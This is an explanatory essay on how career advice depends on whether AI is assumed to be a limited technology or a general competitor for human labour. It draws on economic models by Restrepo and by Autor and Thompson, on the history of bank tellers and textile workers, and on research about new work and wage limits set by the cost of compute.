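# Limited technology or general competitor for human labour? The two assumptions about AI behind career advice

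## The two assumptions and what each tells people to do

Career advice about artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a forecast, often unstated, of how much work AI will leave for people. Some advisers assume that AI is a powerful but limited technology that will take over some work and leave the rest. Others assume that it will become able to do any paid work, so that everyone looking for a job will compete with computers. The two assumptions lead to different advice on whether a long degree is worth its price, which skills to practise and how much to save.

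Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, described the choice to AI researchers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning. If AI will be able to replace everything people do within a few years, he said, perhaps the correct response is to build wealth as quickly as possible, before skills stop mattering. Many in Silicon Valley have chosen that path, and he mentioned the related "permanent underclass" meme, the idea that whoever has no capital when AI takes over will never earn any. If AI instead amplifies what people can do, as Narayanan believes, now is the best time to build skills, especially those that complement AI. He added that anyone who wrongly bets on replacement may waste the best years for learning these skills.

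"Replace" and "amplify" are imprecise, though, and one system can do both to the same person. A few terms from economics make the disagreement clearer.

### Tasks, substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In an example from Teddy Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a portfolio manager sorts email, drafts financial models, coaches junior staff, looks after clients and forms views on what to buy. Automation removes some of a job's tasks before it removes the job. AI is a substitute for a skill when it does the same work, so if it drafts good financial models, skill at drafting them loses value. AI is a complement to a skill when more AI makes that skill more useful. For example, the ability to judge an investment case becomes more useful when models to test the case against are easy to produce. Tawil cautions that tasks don't always separate neatly,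 since the manager may still want to work through the model to understand its assumptions.

Whether a whole economy still needs people depends on a further distinction, between bottleneck and supplementary work, which the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo draws in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the quantity of that work does too, or when an extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. His likely examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics, science and policing. People value supplementary work, but its quantity can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges as examples. Restrepo calls these lists illustrative because the boundary depends on what people in the future want and need, so they are a poor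 guide to choosing an occupation.

### The two assumptions as precise claims

Restrepo's model also contains the most exact statement of what can be called the general-competitor assumption. For each kind of work ω, the quantity that gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

For a task ω, L(ω) is the human labour that goes into it and Q(ω) is the computing capacity, or compute. α(ω) is the amount of compute needed to reproduce one unit of a person's work on the task. If α(ω) is infinite, no amount of compute can do the task. Under the general-competitor assumption, α(ω) eventually becomes finite for every kind of paid work.

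This claim covers even physical work, care and therapy. Restrepo assumes that computers will control machines where a task calls for them. He grants that people may prefer a human therapist, but asks whether they would insist on one if an AI system matched the best therapists in the world, knew its patients perfectly and was available at any hour. In his model, any remaining deficit means that AI needs more compute to do the task, but always a finite amount. He doesn't assume that firms will automate everything they can, because a person may still do some of those tasks more cheaply.

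Under the limited-technology assumption, AI will transform much work but leave some essential tasks that only people can do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a version of this assumption in the same mathematics. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception are easy for people but hard for machines.) If even one essential physical task requires infinite compute, human labour persists however much compute the economy builds. If total compute has a ceiling, human labour may persist even when the task requires a very large but finite amount.

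Others look for the indispensable human task in office work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that growth will depend on people who verify what AI agents produce, decide what the agents should aim at and take on legal liability for the results. Most graduates would probably prefer this to manual work. But the argument requires that AI never learns to check AI well enough to replace the human verifiers, which is close to the point in dispute.

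The word "needs" in the limited-technology assumption matters, because people could keep some jobs without being needed for economic growth. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, that computers cannot replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Yet they conclude that such exceptions may change little. If AI can do enough tasks for output to grow without limit, growth no longer depends on people, and a few remaining jobs in fields like sport would not help most workers. But if people remain necessary for even a small part of essential work, they can move into it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, therefore calls the difference between 99% and 100% automation "enormous" in its guide *How not to lose your job to AI*.

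Both assumptions treat AI as important. Narayanan compares it to the industrial revolution and says he is no sceptic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. But this is partly a recommendation, and Narayanan says in his keynote that keeping AI from owning and running companies will take policy and politics. On this view, people would keep some work because society reserved it for them, regardless of what AI could do. Someone who trains for such work is relying on politics as well as on the limits of the technology.

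Under the limited-technology assumption, skill at the remaining essential tasks keeps earning money, so it makes sense to learn those tasks. Restrepo's model shows what happens to income under the general-competitor assumption. The labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital) falls towards zero as compute expands. This is the reasoning behind the advice to "build wealth", since people who own assets have a claim on income that no longer comes through wages. Wages can still be good if total income grows fast enough, so the model does not imply that workers become destitute. The advice under the two assumptions also overlaps more than Narayanan's choice suggests. 80,000 Hours takes full automation seriously and still tells readers to learn skills first, because partial automation will come before full automation.

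### What "AGI" does and does not settle

Public debate usually calls the general competitor artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with no agreed definition. Narayanan sorts the definitions into those about humanlike abilities across a range of thinking and those about performing economically valuable tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Google's definition as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI by economically valuable tasks. Leaked documents showed Microsoft and OpenAI using a different threshold, $100 billion in profits.

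The confusion began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, disagreed, saying the model did not meet even OpenAI's own definition, according to ifeng's *DeepMind co-founder warns that AI capability must not outrun safety* (2026). Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

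Both groups of definitions have a weakness for anyone planning a career. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which uses a large collection of cognitive tests, states that its measurements do not directly predict automation. Economic definitions are closer to what a worker wants to know, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that they combine a claim about ability with one about deployment and cost. Restrepo's definition avoids some of this problem because it requires only that AI could do all paid work with some finite amount of compute. If AGI in that sense arrived, the general-competitor assumption would be true. An announcement of AGI in any other sense leaves open whether a particular occupation will last.

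### How much AI can do, and how fast it spreads

Both assumptions are about scope, meaning how much work AI will eventually be able to do. Neither implies when or how quickly firms and people will adopt AI and reorganise work around it, a process economists call diffusion. People in this debate often confuse scope with the speed of diffusion.

AI could have general ability and still be adopted slowly, simply because it is expensive to run. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimates that employing people for them will remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. If that pattern held across all occupations, most people would still go to work even though the general-competitor assumption was true. Forecasters seem to expect at least some such delay. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey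 that closed in February 2026, covered economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but expected labour force participation to fall only slightly and the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts.

The opposite mixture is limited ability with a fast loss of junior posts. AI might handle the drafting and routine coding that firms used to give to beginners, but be unable to replace the judgement of senior staff. Firms could then stop hiring beginners within a few years while experienced staff prospered. US payroll data may already show something like this. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to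 AI fell by 19% relative to less exposed ones, with no comparable gap for experienced workers. Researchers dispute the cause. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies that find no distinct fall in junior hiring, and another in which the apparent effect of AI becomes much weaker after an adjustment for remote work. Whether or not AI explains these figures, a graduate could have a terrible decade even if the limited-technology assumption is true.

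Narayanan's own case draws on claims about both scope and speed. On scope, he says that evaluating AI systems and deciding where they should go are very resistant to automation. On speed, he says that organisations will take decades to adapt, and he expects the barriers to fall gradually. The distinction matters more to younger listeners, because a delay of twenty years covers the rest of most careers for someone aged 50 but less than half of a working life for someone aged 20.

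### Three camps in the debate

Tawil's report, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in April 2026, sorts the best-known forecasters into three loose camps.

| Camp | What it expects | People Tawil places there | When AI will do many work tasks reliably | Strength of job creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | AI substitutes for much white-collar labour over roughly a decade | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), economist Anton Korinek | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak |
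| Patient | AI displaces and complements labour gradually, over several decades or longer | Narayanan, Kapoor, economist Daron Acemoglu | After more than 10 years | Moderate |
| Excited | AI creates more opportunities for human labour than it removes | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, economist David Autor | Views vary | Strong |

The last two columns correspond to the disputes that, in Tawil's analysis, divide the camps. On how fast AI will progress and how much barriers will slow its adoption, the alarmed camp points to growing investment and to AI that speeds up AI research. The patient camp answers that current systems have basic limitations, make unpredictable errors and fit awkwardly into existing organisations.

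The two sides disagree about whether the money saved by using AI will lead to new jobs. The excited expect firms to rebuild jobs around tasks that only people can do, customers to spend what they save on other human services, and cheap AI to make new kinds of business possible. The alarmed fear that AI will take over some jobs entirely, and that new firms with few employees will force older employers to lay people off faster. Tawil illustrates the risk with a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. Productivity per worker rises, but employment falls because the kiosks create too little new work.

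Optimists about AI differ widely. Andreessen writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Autor thinks AI could help to restore middle-class work if people use it well, but says explicitly that this is not a forecast. Readers who take career advice from an optimist would benefit from knowing which kind of optimism it is based on.

The camps only partly match the two assumptions. Korinek's view fits the assumption that AI will be a general competitor, since he has suggested that labour may become optional for the economy if efforts to build AGI succeed. Amodei's warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years would fit either assumption, because it concerns one part of the labour market and how fast it changes. The startup co-founder Matthew Barnett, whom Tawil quotes as a more extreme case, puts the chance of wages crashing below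 subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, so much of his pessimism concerns a period after today's graduates have retired. The patient camp is just as mixed. Tawil places in it the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who write that AI won't make people's jobs easier, as well as Narayanan, who expects an industrial revolution.

One problem is that Tawil's first dispute combines progress in AI with the speed of its adoption. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, separate the two with a chart whose axes are how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable system and its effects. They place themselves high on both. They call the obstacles "bottlenecks", but they use the word more broadly than Restrepo does and include regulation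 and the years that clinical trials take.

Tawil also allows that the camps could be right one after another. Slow adoption might prove the patient right for some years, until a research breakthrough removed the main obstacles and brought what the alarmed fear or the excited hope for. Someone who chose a career during the slow years would then face the change halfway through that career.

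## How partial automation changes what a skill is worth

Under either assumption, AI will probably do parts of many jobs before it can do all of most jobs. During that time, the number of a job's tasks that AI can do is a poor predictor of what will happen to the people in that job. Pay can rise in one occupation and fall in another even when computers take over similar tasks in both.

Suppose a kitchen designer spends ten hours on each design, five of them drawing, and AI takes over the drawing. Each design then costs the firm less to produce, and if the firm has competitors, the price falls too. Customers may order many more designs or hardly any more. The designer's remaining tasks, such as finding out how a family cooks, now fill the whole week, so skill at them becomes more useful, while skill at drawing loses its value. Workers also enter or leave the occupation. If drawing took years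 to learn, people who can't draw can now become kitchen designers and compete for the work. If drawing was the easy part, the job becomes harder to enter.

### Demand and the number of jobs

The customers' response depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Call it e. Suppose that automation cuts the labour in each unit of output to a fraction a of what it was, and that the price falls to the same fraction. Setting all the starting values at 1:

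price = a

units sold = a^(−e)

employment = labour per unit × units sold = a × a^(−e) = a^(1−e)

If AI halves the labour in each unit, a is 0.5, and the results are:

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Units sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

When e is below 1, customers buy only a little more and jobs disappear. When it is above 1, the extra sales more than make up for the labour saved. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* gives an example of each. Someone who files one tax return a year won't file more just because accountants have become cheaper. But people took far more rides when ride-sharing apps made taxis cheaper and easier to use.

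The rule treats labour as the only cost and AI as free. If labour makes up only half the cost of a product, halving the labour cuts the price by a quarter. Even with an elasticity of 2, employment then falls to 0.89 of its old level, and the elasticity must reach about 2.4 to keep employment from falling. A firm without competitors may also keep the saving as profit instead of cutting its price. In some occupations, the market doesn't set employment. 80,000 Hours gives the example of nurses in Britain's National Health Service, whose numbers depend on the government. The rule also holds wages, customers' incomes and the quality of the product constant.

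With an elasticity of 2, the rule gives 100 times as many jobs when people do 1% of the original labour in each unit, and none when they do 0%. This is a simplification, since no real market would stay that responsive while prices fell by 99%. But it shows why, under the general-competitor assumption, a long rise in employment doesn't rule out a later collapse, because cheaper output creates jobs only while each unit still requires some human work.

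### Which tasks disappear

For someone choosing a skill, pay matters as well as the number of jobs. MIT researchers Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that pay depends on whether automation removes the hard tasks in a job or the easy ones.

They define expertise as the ability to do a particular task. It earns extra pay when few people have it. They also assume that each worker must do every task in the job that machines don't. Most professionals, for example, file their own travel claims, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. A person can therefore enter an occupation only if they can do its hardest remaining task.

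In the model, skilled tasks lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and machines take them over from the bottom up. In an occupation whose hardest task sits at 0.6, pay rises as machines advance from 0.3 to 0.5, because they do more of the supporting work cheaply while nobody new becomes able to enter. When machines reach 0.6, the only tasks left are generic ones such as greeting customers or packing light boxes. Anyone can do those, so people move in from other unskilled work, and pay drops at once to the unskilled wage. If the model is right, a few years of good pay rises in a partly automated occupation are weak evidence that its skills will last, because pay is still rising just before it falls.

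The assumed order in which machines advance is also a simplification, since AI may well learn some highly skilled office tasks before it can do generic physical ones.

#### How they measured expertise

Autor and Thompson tested these ideas on 303 US occupations. They combined task descriptions from two official databases, one from 1977 and one from 2018, with census figures on pay and employment for 1980 and 2018.

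The researchers scored the difficulty of a task by how rare the words in its description are. Specialists coin words for things that they meet often and other people don't, so "elasticity" is a fairly good sign that the speaker is an economist. The scores come from a guide to word frequency that educators use, based on 60,000 samples of text. A word scores higher if it is uncommon and if it appears mainly in one subject. "Luminance", for example, is almost 1,000 times less common than "color". The researchers adjusted the scores using a list of words that ten-year-olds know, because words like "mop" are rare in print but not difficult. They then averaged the scores across the words in each task and across the tasks in each occupation.

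This crude-sounding measure predicts pay quite well. Occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018, and a smaller gap remained after adjusting for workers' education. The measure works badly for managers, whose official task descriptions include vague phrases like "improve efficiency".

Next, the researchers used a language model to convert each task description into numbers that represent its meaning, and matched the 1977 tasks with those of 2018. Tasks without a match had either disappeared since 1977 or been added by 2018. File clerks, for instance, stopped operating keypunch machines and began entering data into computer systems.

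#### What happened to pay and jobs

Pay rose when an occupation lost easy tasks or gained hard ones, and fell when it lost hard tasks or gained easy ones. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with an 18% rise in pay, but actual changes in expertise were much smaller. A more realistic rise of 0.1 standard deviations over a decade went with about 1.8% higher pay and 5.1% fewer jobs. These changes are relative to other occupations, with the number of tasks held constant.

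The number of tasks had a separate effect. An occupation whose number of tasks grew by 10% had about 3.3% higher pay and 14% more jobs. Autor and Thompson interpret this as a change in how much work employers want from the occupation. A change in expertise instead alters how many people can do the work, which would explain why it moves pay and employment in opposite directions.

Autor and Thompson's main example compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost harder tasks, such as flagging goods priced below a government support level, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. The table adds two more occupations from their 2026 lecture slides on *Expertise*.

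| Occupation | What machines took over | Change in jobs, 1980–2018 | Change in hourly pay, 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly easier tasks | −31% (1.62 to 1.11 million) | +39% ($13.07 to $18.17) |
| Inventory clerks | Mostly harder tasks | +175% (0.54 to 1.48 million) | −13% ($14.30 to $12.43) |
| Proofreaders | Easier tasks, such as laying proof and copy side by side | −60% | +44% |
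| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Knowledge of the streets | +249% | +16% |
| Other occupations, for comparison | | +49% | +20% |

In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson explains that taxi drivers stood out by knowing the local streets until satellite navigation automated that knowledge. Their pay still rose over the whole period, but by less than pay elsewhere. 80,000 Hours says ride-sharing apps caused a sharper change, cutting drivers' pay by about 20% while tripling the number of drivers.

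#### How far to trust the result

These figures describe occupations and can mislead the people who work in them. An accounting clerk who lost her job in 1995 gained nothing from the 39% rise in her occupation's average pay. That rise could have happened because each clerk earned more or because the less skilled clerks left. In the published version of *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson suspect that both happened across the occupations they studied, but they can't separate the two with confidence.

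The job losses also have another possible explanation, which the paper acknowledges. The model assumes that demand for every occupation's output has an elasticity above 1. If demand for bookkeeping was less elastic than that, the employment rule alone would predict fewer accounting clerks, regardless of how the difficulty of their work changed. Changes in expertise also explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations that remained after other adjustments.

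In a further test of cause and effect, the researchers calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. They chose routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, because computers were best at them. These made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two thirds of those that later disappeared. Average expertise would rise by about two standard deviations for accounting clerks and fall by about two for payroll clerks, although the two groups had earned similar wages in 1980. The calculations used only the 1977 descriptions, yet they predicted fairly well which occupations would gain or lose pay relative to others.

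The predictions did less well on employment. Across 300 occupations, Autor and Thompson found no clear effect on the number of jobs until they dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and similar machines. They note that these cases run counter to their model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. It may be reasonable to treat telephone operators as an exception if AI is a limited technology, but they are the most relevant case in the data if it is a general competitor for human labour.

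The study still suggests that anyone assessing a job would learn more from asking which tasks took longest to learn, and whether AI is taking over those or the others, than from counting the tasks AI can do. Experienced workers gain when AI removes the easy tasks, provided they keep their jobs, while people outside the occupation may gain when it removes the hard ones. For example, 80,000 Hours suggests that nurses with AI advice might do work that once required a doctor. This would be good for nurses, but less so for a student about to spend many years becoming a doctor.

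### Bank tellers and textile workers

People who expect AI to create jobs often cite bank tellers, who serve customers at the counter. The economist James Bessen collected figures on tellers and cash machines (ATMs) from scattered sources, as Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) recounts. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of ATMs in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015).

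The usual explanation is that ATMs took over cash handling, so each branch needed fewer tellers. According to 80,000 Hours, the number fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more of their time talking to customers.

Bessen's figures support only part of this story. In Finch Capital's *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs rather than replacing*, he reports that a branch in the average urban market went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. On these figures, urban teller jobs fell by about 7% (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93), so the new branches replaced most, but not all, of the urban jobs that ATMs removed. The national total could still have risen, since it includes other places and covers slightly different years.

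ATMs also don't explain all the new branches. The Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, describes the long expansion of branches as "enabled by deregulation", meaning the removal of legal restrictions on banks. It is unclear how much of the growth came from deregulation and how much from lower costs, and each probably made the other more effective. But the urban figures imply that without any new branches, the number of tellers would have fallen by 35%. If banks would have opened most of the branches anyway once the law allowed it, the change in the law did more to save the tellers' jobs than cheaper service did. There is no reason to expect similar luck in every occupation that AI partly automates.

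Teller employment also grew slowly as ATMs spread. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970. If that count is comparable with Bessen's, the occupation gained more than 200,000 jobs between 1970 and 1985 but only 27,000 in the next 17 years, when ATMs were spreading fastest. Most other occupations were growing much faster by then.

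Managers had some choice about how the machines changed tellers' jobs. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of two American banks, found that the banks reorganised lower-skilled work differently, with different effects on tellers. At both banks, technology and restructuring raised the earnings of workers with degrees.

The optimistic version of the story leaves out the fall in teller jobs after online and mobile banking let customers do most of their business without visiting a branch. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010 and job advertisements by almost two thirds. Only 4% of tellers move up into better-paid jobs such as loan officer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. Someone who became a teller at 22 in 1985 was 47 in 2010,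 with perhaps two decades of work left in a shrinking occupation.

*Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) contrasts two technologies. ATMs did some of a teller's tasks, but customers still used branches. Smartphones gave customers a reason not to visit a branch. The employment rule can't predict this kind of change because it assumes that customers keep buying the same product. A kitchen designer might still have work when AI can do the drawing, but lose it to an app that lets families design their own kitchens.

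Textiles followed a similar course over a longer period. According to 80,000 Hours, machines such as the spinning jenny and the water frame greatly raised productivity in eighteenth-century Britain, and the industry still employed over one million people. Employment began to fall a generation later, as the power loom automated more of the work and foreign competition grew. US textile employment also rose and then fell during the nineteenth century.

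Falling elasticity of demand could explain part of the decline. When cloth is expensive, a lower price lets many people buy clothes they couldn't afford before. Once most people have enough, further price cuts sell little extra, so each improvement in productivity removes jobs. Foreign competition makes it hard to say how much of the decline this explains. 80,000 Hours warns that the turning point is hard to predict. That is a problem for people entering partly automated fields such as radiology, translation or software engineering, because they can't tell from rising employment today how soon it will start to fall.

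### New work and whether people will get it

Tellers and weavers could at least look for jobs in other occupations, including some that hadn't existed when they started work. Economists call new tasks that need human labour "new work", and these tasks are the main reason two centuries of automation have not left most people without jobs. Almost everyone once worked in agriculture, but only a couple of percent of people in rich countries do today, and 80,000 Hours puts incomes in those countries at around 100 times their old level.

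MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises a 2026 paper by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, which has the best recent figures on new kinds of work. The researchers used US census records from 1940 and 1950 and survey data from 2011 to 2023, including the job titles people wrote in themselves. Between 2011 and 2023, 18% of US workers held jobs that had first appeared since 1970. That is a large share, but it took roughly half a century to build up, which is too long for a worker who loses a job next year to wait.

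New work also pays more than existing work for people with similar characteristics. The premium is highest in the newest jobs and shrinks over time, which suggests that it comes from a temporary shortage of people with the right skills. It is four times larger, and lasts longer, when the new work stems from technology than when it stems from changes in taste, income or population. Starting early in a new technical field therefore seems to bring higher pay, but only for a time.

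The gains don't go mainly to the people whom automation displaces. Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new jobs, and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold one than people who had only finished high school. Much of the new work in 1950 was in factories and offices, but more recent new work is mostly professional and managerial. The new jobs open to people without degrees are now more often in health and personal services, where pay tends to be lower. But people who did new work in 1940 were unusually likely to be doing it in 1950, often in a different new job, so learning one new occupation may make the next easier to enter.

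Governments can add to the supply of new jobs. During the Second World War, the US government commissioned large factories. In 1940, the counties that got them had about the same share of workers in new jobs as similar counties. In 1950, their share was 0.35 percentage points higher.

Even so, new work hasn't fully offset automation in recent decades. The labour share of US income has fallen by 10% since the early 2000s, according to the MIT Stone Center, and many other industrial countries show a similar pattern.

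The larger objection is that AI may do the new tasks too. Earlier machines were built for particular tasks, so people usually did new tasks first because no machine existed for them. Under the general-competitor assumption, a general AI system might be able to attempt a new task as soon as it appears, so new tasks would be no safer from AI than old ones.

80,000 Hours illustrates the difference between 99% and 100% automation with a model from the research institute Epoch AI. In one scenario, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Wages rise tenfold until around 2037, then crash to zero. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising. The dates are assumptions rather than a forecast. In this model, new work protects wages only if AI never learns to do some of that work.

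The history of farming and textiles can't settle whether it will, because displaced workers in both cases could move into work that machines couldn't do. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily reprints, Oks similarly doesn't think it is worth "leaning on the history of past technologies for comfort", though he is optimistic about the human future.

New work is more likely to pay off under the limited-technology assumption, but AI could still shorten the period of extra pay. The wage premium for a new skill lasts while few people have it. If AI learned a new technical skill within two years, or taught it to large numbers of beginners, early entrants would have less time to profit from it. An early sign would be extra pay in new technical jobs disappearing much faster than it did in the 2011–2023 data.

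## How wages are set when AI can do every task

New tasks protect wages only while people can do something that AI can't. In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero even once AI can do every task, because a person who does a job frees computing power for other work. But an employer will pay that person at most what the freed computing power is worth.

Restrepo models the work done on a task as X = L + Q / α, where L is human labour, Q is compute, and α is the amount of compute that replaces an hour of a person's work. He assumes that α is finite for every task and that total compute grows without limit. He also assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every kind of work doubles output. Markets in the model are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn what an extra unit of labour or compute adds to output.

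### Why AI takes over every bottleneck

In an economy with two kinds of bottleneck work, farming and planning deliveries, AI might at first do the planning while people do the farming. As compute grows, the economy gets more planning than it can use, while the harvest stays the same size. An extra hour of farm work is then worth far more than an extra hour of planning, which adds almost nothing. Eventually, moving some compute from planning to running farm machinery increases output, even if AI is inefficient at farm work. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck. Only supplementary work can stay entirely human, because the economy can grow without more of it.

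Optimists often reply that comparative advantage will protect human jobs. According to this principle, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work for which it gives up the least other output. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary is still better off leaving the typing to him and spending her time on law.

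Restrepo accepts the principle of comparative advantage but argues that AI would still do some of every kind of essential work. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but a large enough country produces both goods and so sets the price at which they exchange. AI would be the large country. Suppose it needs ten chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour) to match an hour of human farming, and one chip-hour to match an hour of human planning. People have a comparative advantage in farming, so they farm. But once AI farms too, nobody will pay more for an hour of human farming than the price of ten chip-hours, which would produce the same food.

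Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds that comparative advantage does not determine how well the remaining work pays. The principle can hold even when wages are too low to buy food. The secretary has a job because the lawyer's time is scarce. If she could copy herself for less than his wage, she would have no reason to pay him that much.

### The compute a person saves

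When AI does part of every kind of work, an hour of human labour has the same effect on output as some extra compute. Someone who spends an hour on a task with an α of 20 frees 20 chip-hours for other uses. Restrepo can therefore add people and computers together. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A × (Q + CEU₁ × H₁ + CEU₂ × H₂ + …)

H₁ is the labour available from people with the first skill, H₂ from people with the second, and so on. CEU, short for "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to reproduce an hour of these people's work on the most compute-intensive task they can do. A is the output that one more unit of compute adds.

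In an economy that still needs people, more computers can make each worker more valuable, because workers do the tasks that computers can't. In Restrepo's formula, compute and labour simply add up. Another data centre raises output but doesn't change what another hour of labour contributes. The wage for a skill is therefore

wage = A × CEU

Suppose it takes 20 chip-hours to reproduce an hour of someone's work. If a chip-hour costs $2, an employer will pay that person at most $40 an hour, because above that the chips are cheaper. If the price of a chip-hour falls to $0.50, the limit falls to $10. For this one worker, the limit also falls to $10 if a better algorithm cuts the requirement from 20 chip-hours to 5 while a chip-hour still costs $2.

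Costs like these have been falling quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $40 limit would drop to about $3 within a year. The figure comes from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so it may not apply to a whole job. It also covers only things that AI can already do. But it suggests that once AI can do a task, even at a high cost, workers' pay could soon come under pressure.

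In the model, people respond by moving to whichever of their tasks saves the most compute. Their pay then depends on how much computation a task takes, which can differ greatly from how hard it is for people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that a simple computer needs one operation to do a sum, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Walking over rough ground feels effortless but takes a lot of computation. An accountant who can also mend roofs might therefore end up earning a roofer's wage, regardless of how long the accounting qualification took.

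People in supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than the cost of the compute that could do the same work, because firms would switch to compute if their pay rose above that limit. Some of these occupations could therefore last a long time without paying much more, which matters to anyone who chooses a career mainly because it seems unlikely to be automated.

The limit on wages can rise if AI also improves technology. Restrepo extends the model to scientific work, so that technology multiplies both output and wages. Technology grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which is higher when new ideas become harder to find more quickly. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 4, wages grow by about 5% a year and output by about 25%, so workers' share of income keeps shrinking even as their wages rise.

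### When the labour share would vanish

In the basic model, the labour share can be no higher than

human compute / (total compute + human compute)

where human compute is the sum of everyone's compute-equivalent units. The number of people is limited and compute is not, so the share tends to zero. Other models reach the same result. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that after full automation, the share of income going to physical capital such as computers and robots approaches 100%.

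Restrepo's figures suggest that this point is still some way off. He puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains therefore perform between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 operations a second, which is 80,000 to 8 million times as many as all the computers. With those numbers, the formula allows a labour share above 99.99%.

AI's total computing power could catch up with that of all human brains within a worker's career. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* cites a newer estimate that the world's AI computers could perform about 10^22 operations a second in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total AI computing power grew at that rate from 2025, it would match eight billion brains between about 2035 and 2040. Nobody knows whether chip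 factories and power stations can sustain such growth for that long.

The comparison with brains could also be badly wrong, because a task may need much less computation than a brain performs while doing it. The brain of someone filling in a form is also controlling posture, processing everything in view and keeping the body alive. And as with arithmetic, brains didn't evolve to do office work, so they may do it very inefficiently.

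*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives rough figures of 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second for reasoning by a language model, and 10^15 to 10^18 for controlling a robot in real time. If a person's work took 10^13 operations a second, reproducing the work of eight billion people would require eight times the AI compute of 2025. If it took 10^11, the AI compute of 2025 would be more than enough. However, the formula values people by the most compute-intensive task they can do, so anyone able to do skilled physical work would still be valued much more highly.

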